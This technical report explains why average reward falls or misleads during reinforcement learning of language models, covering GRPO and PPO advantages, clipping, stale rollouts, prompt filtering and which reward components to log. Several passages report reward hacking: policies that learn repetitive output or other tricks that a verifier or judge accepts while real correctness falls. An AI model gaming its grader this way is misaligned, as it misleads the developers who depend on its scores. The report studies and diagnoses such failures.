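# Reward crashes in reinforcement learning for language models: telling policy, exploration, critic, proxy and pipeline failures apart

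## The training loop and what people mean by a reward crash

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes responses to prompts, a program or a second model scores each response, and an optimiser changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned from large amounts of text and usually from worked examples. It helps chat assistants follow human preferences and improves reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

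A reward crash is a fall in the average score during this training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw one while training Qwen3 models, a family of open models from Alibaba, to solve problems over several turns using tools. They describe runs that learn steadily for a while and then fail catastrophically, and say this matches what many others have seen. Quite different faults can produce that curve, and telling them apart requires knowing what each part of the system does.

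### One training step on one problem

A training step starts when the system draws a batch of prompts from a dataset and passes them to the generator, a program built to produce text quickly. One prompt might be "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", to which the answer is 24. The generator runs the current version of the model, called the policy. Given the text so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the generator picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. For the divisor question, the generator might write four responses, ending in 24, 20, 12 and 36. Each response is a rollout, and the four together are a group.

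Exploration can fail here. The policy learns only from the responses it tries, so if all four factorise 360 in the same wrong way, even careful grading won't reveal the right way. Engineers watch for this with entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 (in natural-log units) when two tokens share it equally. Training software usually logs the average over all tokens in the batch.

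The grader then scores each response. For a maths problem the grader is typically a verifier, a program that extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the stored one. Here it gives 1 to the response that ends in 24 and 0 to the rest. That number is the reward, though many systems add a bonus for correct formatting or subtract a penalty for length before recording it. Where no program can check the answer, a reward model (a network trained to predict human judgements) scores the response instead.

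Two families of failure can start with the grader. In a proxy failure, the reward stops tracking the developers' goal. The verifier reads only the last number, so a lucky guess of 24 earns as much as a proof, and training may push the policy towards guessing. In a pipeline failure, the software is at fault. For example, the extractor might fail to recognise "twenty-four" and give a correct response a zero. Pipeline failures can also start elsewhere in the loop, since every step depends on code.

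The trainer, a separate program, then converts rewards into advantages. An advantage is how much better a response or token did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and its size determines the strength of the update. The two most common algorithms compute their baselines differently. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which uses a critic, a learned function that, for language models, predicts the expected reward from a partial response. Critic failure occurs when the critic predicts badly, which can push a sound policy in the wrong direction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which uses the average reward of the group as the baseline instead of a critic. An engineer with a crashed GRPO run can therefore rule out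 critic failure immediately.

The trainer uses the advantages to compute a gradient, the direction in which to move the model's weights, and takes a step. The gradient norm is the overall size of the batch's gradient before the trainer applies any cap. A batch whose gradient is too large or points in the wrong direction can cause policy failure, which is damage to the policy's ability to produce good responses at all.

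Finally, the trainer sends the new weights back to the generator, and the next step begins. In many systems, the two programs come from different codebases. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), for example, uses vLLM as the generator and FSDP as the trainer in its experiments, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text under the same weights. This mismatch is also a pipeline failure, and it never appears in the grader's logs.

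### From rewards to an update

GRPO computes the advantage of response *i* in a group as

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and gives that value to every token in the response. The divisor example has rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct response therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in the correct response shares the +1.73, including any false start that the model later abandoned.

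*DeepSeekMath* does not specify whether to divide by *n* or *n* − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. With *n* − 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. The signs and proportions stay the same, but two GRPO implementations can differ by 15 per cent in the size of their updates on a group of four.

The division matters more when success is rare. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. If exactly one is right, it gets an advantage of about +7.9 and the other 63 get −0.13 each. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the normalisation gives more weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but this gives less weight to hard problems where the model could learn from one lucky sample.

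If all four responses are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the advantage is 0/0, which is undefined. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Either way, a zero-variance group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

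This gives a cheap check on how much of a batch is doing any work. The publisher Manning, in its outline of a book chapter on GRPO, describes the mean advantage as mostly a sanity check, because it should stay near zero by construction, and the standard deviation of the advantages as the sign of a usable learning signal. One can be more exact. With groups of equal size, advantages within a mixed group have a variance of 1 and those within a zero-variance group have a variance of 0, so the standard deviation over the whole batch is the square root of the share of mixed groups. A reading of 0.5 means that three groups in four are teaching the model nothing. (This holds for division by *n*, with no filtering and a negligible constant in the denominator.)

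PPO and GRPO then share a rule for turning advantages into a change of weights. For each token the trainer computes an importance ratio *r*, the probability of the token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The objective to maximise, averaged over tokens, is

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − e, 1 + e)A)

where clip forces *r* into the range between 1 − e and 1 + e. Schulman and colleagues suggested e = 0.2. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch the two policies are the same and *r* is 1, so the clip does nothing. It comes into play when the trainer takes several steps on one batch, and Lambert gives one to four as common practice. *DeepSeekMath* used a single step, which in principle leaves the clip idle throughout.

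Suppose a later step has raised the probability of a token in the correct response from 0.50 to 0.65, so that *r* = 1.3. The first term is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the second is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The minimum is the second term, which does not depend on the weights, so the token no longer contributes to the update. Now suppose the probability of a token in a wrong response has risen by the same amount. The terms are 1.3 × (−0.58) = −0.75 and 1.2 × (−0.58) = −0.69. The minimum is now the first, unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. Schulman and colleagues explain that the rule ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. This removes the incentive to move further, but a single large step can still overshoot the range.

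"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports tests of the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. On a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result, training without a clip or any other penalty averaged −0.39, and training with e = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The first average was negative because the unclipped runs on one task ended up much worse than random. These results show that reusing a batch without a clip or other penalty can leave a policy worse than an untrained one. They don't indicate how large the effect would be in a language model, because the policies tested were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

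Many systems also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The distance between them is called the KL to reference. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the two agree, q is 1 and the estimate is zero. If the policy has doubled the token's probability, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* puts this penalty in the objective with a weight of 0.04, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts a penalty from the reward. With that PPO setup, the recorded reward can fall because the policy has drifted, even while the grader's scores hold steady. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit the penalty to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now do the same.

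### What different authors call a crash or a collapse

In the most literal sense, a reward crash is a fall in training reward. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, a run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. Its reward on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition not used in training, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The fall can be much faster. *Stop Summation* (2025) documents a run in which the metrics first looked odd at step 361 and both reward and accuracy had dropped sharply by step 365, after the model had learned to produce long, repetitive responses that the verifier accepted as correct.

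A reward crash can also be hard to reproduce. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, on a question-answering dataset. Within the first 60 steps of one run, accuracy and the formatting reward fell to zero while the loss and the gradient spiked. The researchers repeated the run with the same seeds, and the crash did not recur. They used the second run for their results, which is reasonable enough, but if other teams do the same without mentioning it, published reward curves will make crashes look rarer than they are.

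Other papers define collapse without reference to the reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studies rewards that favour short answers, counts a run as a "reward collapse" when the average reasoning length falls below a task-dependent threshold (500 tokens for MATH-500) and accuracy stays at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 steps or more. This criterion is unusually explicit and describes a model that has stopped reasoning before it answers, but it leaves some room for judgement. "5 per cent" could mean percentage points or a proportion of the peak, and the paper marks the onset of one collapse at a point where responses still averaged 1,634 tokens in total. Total length is not the same as reasoning length, but the gap between 1,634 tokens and the threshold is wide enough to suggest that the onset was dated by accuracy.

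A third usage refers to the loss of variation in rewards within groups. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book-length account of failed training runs on one or a few graphics processors, calls this "advantage collapse" and links it to rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. When most groups have zero variance, learning stalls. The average reward need not fall. It may stay at zero because every problem is too hard, or close to one because the model has mastered the whole dataset. The second case is arguably not a failure. Lee and colleagues treat the same loss of variance as part of the mechanism behind reward collapse rather than as the collapse itself.

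Verma's table of contents uses "collapse" for several kinds of failure: entropy collapse, strategy collapse, routing collapse, "linear-reward collapse" and "catastrophic collapse", as well as advantage collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses "reward collapse" for a rapid training failure caused by how the data was prepared. The developers had cut each multi-turn trajectory into several training samples, which then shared a long common beginning. They fixed the problem by taking one turn from each trajectory.

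An older meaning is unrelated to training a policy. In 2023, reward-model researchers used "reward collapse" for a defect in the reward models themselves. Developers often train a reward model on rankings of responses, which can lead the model to produce the same distribution of scores for every prompt, whether it is an open-ended request with many good answers or a factual question with one. This defect may well mislead a policy later trained against the model, but it can exist without a fall in any training curve.

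Finally, what developers care about most can get worse while the reward rises. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows reward rising quickly under two kinds of learned reward model as responses grew repetitive and accuracy on downstream tasks declined. Some authors would call this a collapse too, although the reward alone would look like progress.

In this report, a reward crash is a sharp or sustained fall in measured reward during training, whatever its cause. Measured reward is the number the training system records, including any format bonus, length penalty or KL penalty. It can diverge from the held-out score, which is performance on tasks and a grader that training does not use. In the *Linking Process to Outcome* runs, the held-out score fell without a reward crash.

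A crash in this sense is a symptom, and the five families (policy, exploration, critic, proxy and pipeline failure) are causes, sorted by the part of the loop where the trouble starts. The grouping is an informal convenience, and a single run can belong to more than one family. The *Stop Summation* run began as a proxy failure, because the verifier rewarded repetition, and became a policy failure within five updates, when the model could do little but repeat itself. The evidence given is not enough to place the Gemma run in any family. A gradient spike and a reward of zero would fit a destructive update, but they would also fit a grading or numerical fault that fed the trainer a bad batch. The failure did not recur, so it could not be examined further.

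## Why the average reward hides the cause

A reward curve plots one number per training step, the mean reward over every response in the batch. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 8,192 responses per step, 16 for each of 512 prompts. Each response's reward may be a sum of several parts. When the mean falls, the curve doesn't show which responses scored lower or which part of the reward fell.

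### What goes into the average

Call a response valid if the grader can find an answer in it in the required form. Suppose a valid response earns a format bonus f, a correct answer earns a further 1, and an invalid response earns nothing. For prompts of type k, let v_k be the share of responses that are valid and a_k the accuracy among the valid ones. If type k makes up a share w_k of the batch, then

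mean reward = Σ_k w_k v_k (a_k + f) − L − K

where L is the average length penalty and K the average KL penalty. (K is zero in systems that put the KL penalty in the objective instead, as *DeepSeekMath* did.)

In an example run with no penalties, 95 per cent of responses are valid, 60 per cent of the valid responses are correct, and each valid response earns a bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.665. The row on prompt mix below also assumes that 67 per cent of the prompts are easy and the rest are hard, and that the model solves easy prompts 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent of the time. Any one of five changes would bring the mean down to about 0.50.

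| What changed | New mean | Log that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid responses fall from 95% to 71.5% | 0.715 × 0.7 = 0.50 | Shares of invalid and truncated responses |
| Accuracy falls from 60% to 42.6% | 0.95 × 0.526 = 0.50 | Accuracy on a fixed set of prompts with a trusted grader |
| The verifier starts to reject 29% of correct answers | 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.71 + 0.1) = 0.50 | Disagreement with a second grader on the same responses |
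| Easy prompts shrink from 67% to 38% of the mix | 0.95 × (0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.50 | Share and solve rate of each prompt type |
| A KL penalty of 0.165 appears | 0.665 − 0.165 = 0.50 | The grader's score before penalties, and the penalty itself |

Splitting the reward into its parts does not distinguish all five cases. A real loss of accuracy, a faulty verifier and a harder mix of prompts each lower the measured accuracy from 0.60 to about 0.43 without changing the valid share or the penalties. An engineer who logs only the parts could not distinguish these three, although the model has become worse only in the first.

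Re-grading saved responses is a way to test the verifier with little compute. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for several trained models, replacing a strict check for an answer inside a particular tag with a check that accepted a number anywhere in the response. Accuracy rose by 0.012 to 0.020 for five of the models and by 0.092 for a sixth, which often reasoned correctly but put the answer in the wrong tag.

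*Autorubric* (2026) reports a crash whose possible causes can be narrowed down. The average training score, based on written criteria, fell from 0.825 on the third pass through 321 prompts to 0.698 on the fifth. On 81 validation prompts, it fell from a peak of 0.795 to 0.629. The validation prompts stayed the same, so a change in the training mix can't explain that fall. Format compliance held steady and the KL to reference stayed bounded. Either the responses got worse or the grader began to score them differently. Entropy fell over the same period, which suggests a policy failure, but the paper acknowledges that its diagnostics can't rule out a badly specified reward.

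A held-out score can be broken down the same way. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored the answer. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Before training, the model gave readable answers to 90.0 per cent of the questions, and 55.6 per cent of those answers were right (0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500). After training, it gave readable answers to only 10.9 per cent, of which 65.7 per cent were right (0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072). If only the rate of readable answers had changed, accuracy would have been 0.061, so the drop in that rate accounts for the whole fall.

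It is harder to tell whether the model could still reason about law. The 65.7 per cent figure is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the model answered only five questions and got one right. The average training response grew from 136 tokens to about 250, close to the limit of 256. Because the prompt asked for the answer at the end, the limit probably cut off many answers. Meanwhile, measured reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7.

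### A healthy average over an unhealthy run

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps that the model operates by writing Python. At each training step, the model attempted 90 tasks 32 times each. The reward was 1 if the result passed all of the task's unit tests and 0 otherwise. They then retrained the model six times, changing one setting each time. The table shows each run after 90 steps. The held-out score is the percentage of 168 unseen tasks completed, averaged over four attempts.

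| Variant | Training reward | Entropy | Gradient norm | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.014 | 79.5 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 0.999 | 0.194 | 0.018 | 77.7 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 0.994 | 0.140 | 0.019 | 74.1 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 0.993 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 73.5 |
| No KL penalty | 0.984 | 0.038 | 47,000 | 72.5 |
| 8 attempts per task | 0.931 | 0.156 | 0.045 | 63.1 |
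| Two updates per batch | 0.946 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 62.1 |

Every run ended with a training reward above 0.93, and the first five would be hard to tell apart on a chart from 0 to 1. But the run without a KL penalty had a gradient norm more than 700,000 times the next largest. It learned almost exactly as the full recipe did for the first half of training. After about step 70, its entropy collapsed and its score on a separate development set stalled, ending at 81.6 compared with 87.3 for the full recipe.

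The training reward ranks the seven variants almost as the held-out score does, with two neighbouring pairs swapped, a slightly closer match than entropy gives. But the differences between variants are much smaller in training reward. Removing the KL penalty lowered training reward by 0.013 and the held-out score by 7 points. By step 90 the model had made 2,880 attempts at each training task, and it could solve nearly all of those tasks whether or not it could still handle new ones.

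Pu and colleagues trained each variant only once and make no claim about statistical confidence. They estimate evaluation noise alone at about 0.5 points, far less than the 7-point gap, but the effect of a different training seed on the scores is unknown. The last two variants also differ from the full recipe in more than one way. Using 8 attempts per task cuts the training data to a quarter, and making two updates per batch doubles the number of optimiser steps.

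Other researchers have also found that training reward and performance are only loosely related. Yu and colleagues report that the final training reward often has little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), the model with the highest reward on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, did not have the highest accuracy.

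A high average can also come from the wrong part of the reward. If formatting and correctness are each worth up to 1, a model that formats everything perfectly and solves nothing averages 1.0, the same as one that formats 40 per cent of its responses properly and solves 60 per cent of the problems. *PIPer* (2025) describes a mild version of the first case in a model that writes scripts for setting up software. The reward ran from −1 for a badly formatted script to 1 for a perfect one. Before training, the model scored almost zero, close to the minimum for a correctly formatted script.

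Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show two parts of a reward diverging during training. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, the model earned nearly all the length points, but correctness had dipped. With GRPO, correctness later recovered, then began to fall again after about step 400, while the length reward stayed close to perfect. By then the longest response in each batch was growing sharply, but a few very long responses hardly affect the batch average.

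The average reward can also hide a failure in formatting. In a tool-calling experiment by the same researchers, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and correct formatting added 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the correctness reward rose as high as with their best method, but none of the model's responses on the held-out benchmark had the right format.

A policy may also learn to fool the grader. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent while true correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The fault can also be in the trainer. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug that made TRL, a widely used training library, miscalculate importance ratios while the loss and reward curves looked normal. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification.

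### When the average changes its meaning

The shares w_k in the formula can change even when the dataset doesn't. Many GRPO systems discard zero-variance groups and draw more prompts until the batch is full, which Yu and colleagues call dynamic sampling. If the software logs the reward after this filter, the average covers only prompts that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

Suppose the model solves the easy half of its prompts 60 per cent of the time and never solves the hard half. The filter removes the hard half, so the logged average is 0.6. Later the model always solves the easy prompts and solves the hard ones 20 per cent of the time. Now the filter removes the easy half, and with 16 responses per prompt the logged average is about 0.2. The logged average has fallen by two thirds, even though the average over all prompts has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6.

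According to *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), each task type's share after filtering is proportional to its original share times the fraction of its groups with more than one reward value. That fraction is low when the model always fails, rises as it learns and falls again once it always succeeds. The researchers could not reconstruct the mix in their own runs because their logs did not identify the discarded groups. The distortion can be large. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), an easy prompt contributed to an average of 5.26 steps per run and a hard one to 2.14.

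Other selection rules can cap or inflate the average. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts for which at least half the responses are wrong, so with rewards of 0 and 1 the batch average cannot exceed 0.5, however good the model becomes. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) fills the gaps left by its filter with the prompts that have the highest pass rates, which raises the average.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) measured the effect of prompt selection over 24 random seeds, with the model and prompt pool held fixed. Plain GRPO had an average training reward of 0.386. A filter that favoured prompts with a predicted success rate near 0.5 raised this to 0.468, and one that aimed for 0.25 lowered it to 0.287. Although the harder filter's training reward was about 0.10 below plain GRPO's, a preregistered comparison of how well the two methods worked found a difference of 0.006, which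 the paper counts as equivalent to zero.

A curriculum deliberately changes the difficulty of the training problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares plain GRPO with three curricula that give the model varying amounts of help from a teacher. More help makes a problem easier and raises the training reward, so the paper warns against comparing that reward across methods. All four methods reached broadly similar scores by step 1,200 on validation problems without any help. *MTSQL-R1* (2025), which trains a model to write database queries, avoids some of this confusion by tracking the reward separately for each difficulty level.

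An engineer who knows the share and solve rate of each prompt type can divide a fall in accuracy exactly into a part due to the mix and a part due to the model. In the worked example, suppose that easy prompts shrink from 67 to 38 per cent of the mix and the solve rate on them also drops from 80 to 70 per cent, while the solve rate on hard prompts stays at 20 per cent. Overall accuracy then falls from 0.602 to 0.390. The change in mix accounts for 0.29 × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.16 of this fall, where 0.75 is the average of the solve rates on easy prompts before and after. The lower solve rate on easy prompts accounts for 0.525 × 0.10 = 0.05, where 0.525 is the average share of easy prompts.

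The average reward also depends on how the reward is scaled. Yu and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, so an accuracy of 60 per cent appears as an average of 0.2. They also subtract a length penalty that rises from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of 0.5. Sahoo and Shenk express each part of their reward in standard deviations from the starting model's average, so their figure of 1.7 can't be read as a proportion. If a system subtracted the batch mean from the rewards before logging them, the plotted average would be zero at every step.

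GRPO's normalisation of advantages also makes the logged average a poorer guide to the update. *AeSlides* (2026) shows that when the reward is a sum of parts, each part influences the advantage in proportion to its spread within the group. On a prompt with the worked example's rates, the format bonus supplies 0.095 of the 0.665 average, or 14 per cent. Its standard deviation is 0.022, against 0.495 for correctness, so it has about one twenty-third as much influence on the update as correctness does. A bonus that every response earns raises the average but has no effect on the advantages.

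Adding the parts of the reward together also loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026) points out that GRPO gives the same advantage to two responses in a group if their rewards have the same sum, even if one is accurate and badly formatted and the other is the reverse. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in size. Liu, Dong and colleagues give the example of a two-response group, where total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2.

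### The minimum breakdown to log

Training software should record each part of the reward separately, including every penalty, so that engineers don't mistake a growing penalty for a loss of accuracy. Verma lists the reward components among the first things to check when reward rises but evaluation scores fall, and mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy declined.

The log must also include the solve rate and type of each prompt, even when a filter later discards that prompt's group. Without the discarded groups, nobody can tell whether the average reward moved because the model changed or because the mix of prompts did. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) plots the average reward of the selected questions next to validation accuracy and the share of zero-variance groups, which makes the effect of selection much easier to see.

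The spread of rewards within each group can change while the mean barely moves. *RLNVR* (2025) lists eight rewards from a productive early phase of a run and eight from a later phase, when the responses had begun to look alike. The mean falls from 0.364 to 0.360, a change that would be too small to see on most reward curves, while the standard deviation falls from 0.072 to 0.013.

Invalid and truncated responses need separate counts because a response in the wrong format and one cut off at the length limit may both receive zero reward but need different remedies. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, tracked format errors separately. Without a reward for correct formatting, the error rate was still above 20 per cent after 50 steps, and task completion levelled off below 40 per cent. An environment crash can also look like a failed attempt. Pu and colleagues exclude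 episodes that end because of a server fault before they compute advantages, but they did not log how many they excluded.

The last item is a held-out score, taken at regular intervals on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The grader matters as much as the prompts. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used its training judge, a language model, to score responses to held-out prompts, and validation reward rose along with training reward. This is good evidence that the gains extended beyond the training prompts. However, both rewards would also rise if the policy had learned to raise the judge's scores without improving its responses, and the paper had no independent measurements of the judge's reliability. Ruling out this possibility requires a grader that isn't used in training.

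## When updates damage the policy

If the held-out score falls along with the reward, the model has probably got worse. In a policy failure, the updates caused that decline. One bad update need not ruin a run, but the model generates its own training data, so a weaker policy produces a worse batch for the next update.

### How a bad update spreads

Damage to the policy often starts with a token that was unlikely when the generator sampled it. If the token's probability was 0.001 and earlier updates have since raised it to 0.04, its importance ratio is 40. The same rise of 0.039 in a token that started at 0.50 would give a ratio of only 1.08, so very large ratios occur almost entirely on tokens that were rare when sampled.

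The trainer multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio, and rare tokens already have large gradients. A language model computes a raw score for every candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. A small rise in a token's score raises the log of its probability by 1 − p times as much, where p is its current probability. For a token with p = 0.99 and a ratio of 1, the gradient on its score is 0.01 times the advantage. For the rare token, with p = 0.04 and a ratio of 40, it is 40 × 0.96 = 38.4 times the advantage, or 3,840 times as large if the advantages are equal.

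Many trainers cap the gradient norm, which limits the step size but doesn't reduce this imbalance. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), for example, uses a cap of 1.0. If a batch's gradient had a norm of 100, this cap would shrink the whole gradient a hundredfold, including the useful part.

If a rare token has a negative advantage, the update pushes its logit down and pushes up the logits of every other token at that position, most of all the one the model already preferred. The same weights produce every other response, so probabilities shift elsewhere too. The generator then produces the next batch with this altered policy, and any older rollouts the trainer still holds now have ratios further from 1. Those rollouts have more influence on the next update even though they represent the current policy less well.

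Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO runs at Alibaba's Qwen team often collapsed irreversibly. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint did not help, even with different clipping ranges, longer responses or new prompts. Either the policy was already damaged at that checkpoint or the training recipe made it collapse again, and the paper doesn't say how far back the team went.

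*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies systems in which the generator keeps producing samples with old weights while the trainer updates the model. Runs with different random seeds had nearly identical curves and then all collapsed in the same rollout batch. This suggests that the collapse builds up over training and depends on the settings, since one unlucky sample would not affect every run at the same point. The Gemma crash, which did not recur with the same seeds, must have been a different kind of failure.

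### What the clip leaves open

The clip in PPO and GRPO limits high probability ratios only when the advantage is positive. With a ratio r = 10 and a clip range e = 0.2, a token with an advantage of 1 contributes 1.2 to the objective and nothing to the gradient, but a token with an advantage of −1 contributes −10, and the trainer applies its gradient at ten times the normal weight. This negative term grows without limit as r increases.

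As in the divisor example, the unclipped term lowers the probability of a token that has become more likely. That helps only if the advantage is right for that token, but GRPO's shared advantage penalizes a correct step in a failed solution as much as the mistake. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) argues that this makes GRPO more vulnerable to the problem than PPO, whose critic can evaluate tokens separately.

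When Qwen3-4B was trained on maths problems with four updates per batch, the mean ratio of new to old token probability was 1.0002. The ratio was above 1.2 for 0.215 per cent of tokens, and the largest was about 40. A mean near 1 doesn't show that the policy has stayed close to the old one. If tokens come from the old policy, the expected ratio is the sum of old probability × (new probability / old probability) over all possible tokens. This equals the sum of the new probabilities, which is always 1, however far the policy has moved.

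One remedy, dual clipping, adds a second limit for negative advantages. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses it to train agents that operate websites, because a single token with a low original probability could otherwise make the objective arbitrarily negative. With a typical limit of 3, a token with r = 5 and an advantage of −1 contributes −3 to the objective instead of −5. Liu and Chen set the limit at 1.2. In both cases, a token beyond the limit contributes nothing to the gradient.

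The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of competition problems. "Solved at least once" is the share of problems the model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Clipping rule | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| Dual clip, limit of 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Limit of 1.2 for negative advantages | 37.7 | 67.2 |
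| The same, plus a floor of 0.8 for positive advantages | 38.3 | 70.3 |

Liu and Chen call the problem a tail effect, caused by a few tokens with ratios as high as 40. Their results fit this explanation poorly. A limit of 3 removes every such token, yet it left accuracy unchanged and entropy just as low as under GRPO. Loosening the limit from 1.2 to 1.3 cut entropy from 0.39 to 0.045, so the problem seems to come from tokens with ratios only slightly above 1.2. Liu and Chen trained each method with only one seed. GRPO also doubled the model's accuracy in these runs, so they are better evidence about a narrowing range of solutions than about crashes.

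*Group-Relative REINFORCE* tested almost the same rule and got the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school maths problems with stale rollouts and dropped every token with a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2, whatever the sign of its advantage. Training improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later. It was steadier when the trainer restored tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio above 3, or a positive advantage and a ratio below 0.4, whose gradients would pull the policy back toward that range.

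The push that the clip does not limit can also keep a policy stable. The ratio exaggerates the size of this push, but that may matter less than the algebra suggests, since *Group-Relative REINFORCE* found that removing the ratio as a weight, while keeping the ordinary clip, made little difference. The clip does have this gap, but it is uncertain how often the gap causes a crash.

### Old rollouts and large steps

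Generation is slow, so developers often generate one large batch of responses, split it into N mini-batches and update the policy on each. By the last mini-batch, the policy has changed N − 1 times, so the ratios may have moved away from 1. Asynchronous systems add further lag.

*BAPO* (2025) varied this staleness under GRPO. The older the rollouts, the faster entropy fell, the more tokens the clip dropped and the less stable training became. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 1,600 updates with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch. Accuracy was lower at 16 than at 4 for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO alike. Most tokens were still close to the current policy: the paper's own test accepted 80 to 95 per cent of them throughout. (The comparison holds the number of updates fixed, so the model that made 16 per batch refreshed its rollouts 100 times and the one that made 4 refreshed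 them 400 times.)

Clipping also mattered in larger experiments once rollouts were stale. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total. With one update per batch, the most stable method they tried was a basic algorithm with no clip. With two or four updates, removing the clip made training collapse early. Their clip leaves the same gap as GRPO's, but they also limit the weight on any token to 5, so a token with a ratio of 10 still gets a corrective push, at half the strength it would have without the limit.

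Clipping can also discard useful signal. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that the standard range of 0.8 to 1.2 suppresses much of it when rollouts are reused heavily to reduce generation. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning. But it also lets the trainer keep lowering the probability of tokens from bad responses after they have become rare, which the usual floor of 0.8 would prevent. The paper identifies these low-ratio tokens as the trigger for collapse and traces the harmful updates to the text that follows them, which the current policy is now unlikely to write. This differs from Liu and Chen's account, but the two studies used different clips, which let different tokens affect the updates.

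The learning rate has a similar effect to staleness, because a larger step moves the probabilities further. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive a rule that connects the two. They treat the expected reward as a weight on a spring, with momentum in the optimiser acting as inertia and stale rollouts acting as a delayed force. Training becomes unstable when

K × (learning rate) × (steps between refreshes) > 1 − m

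where K measures how strongly the reward returns to its settled value and m is the momentum, often 0.9. If K times the learning rate is 0.01, the model can go 10 steps between refreshes. Doubling the learning rate reduces this to 5. With no momentum the original limit would be 100.

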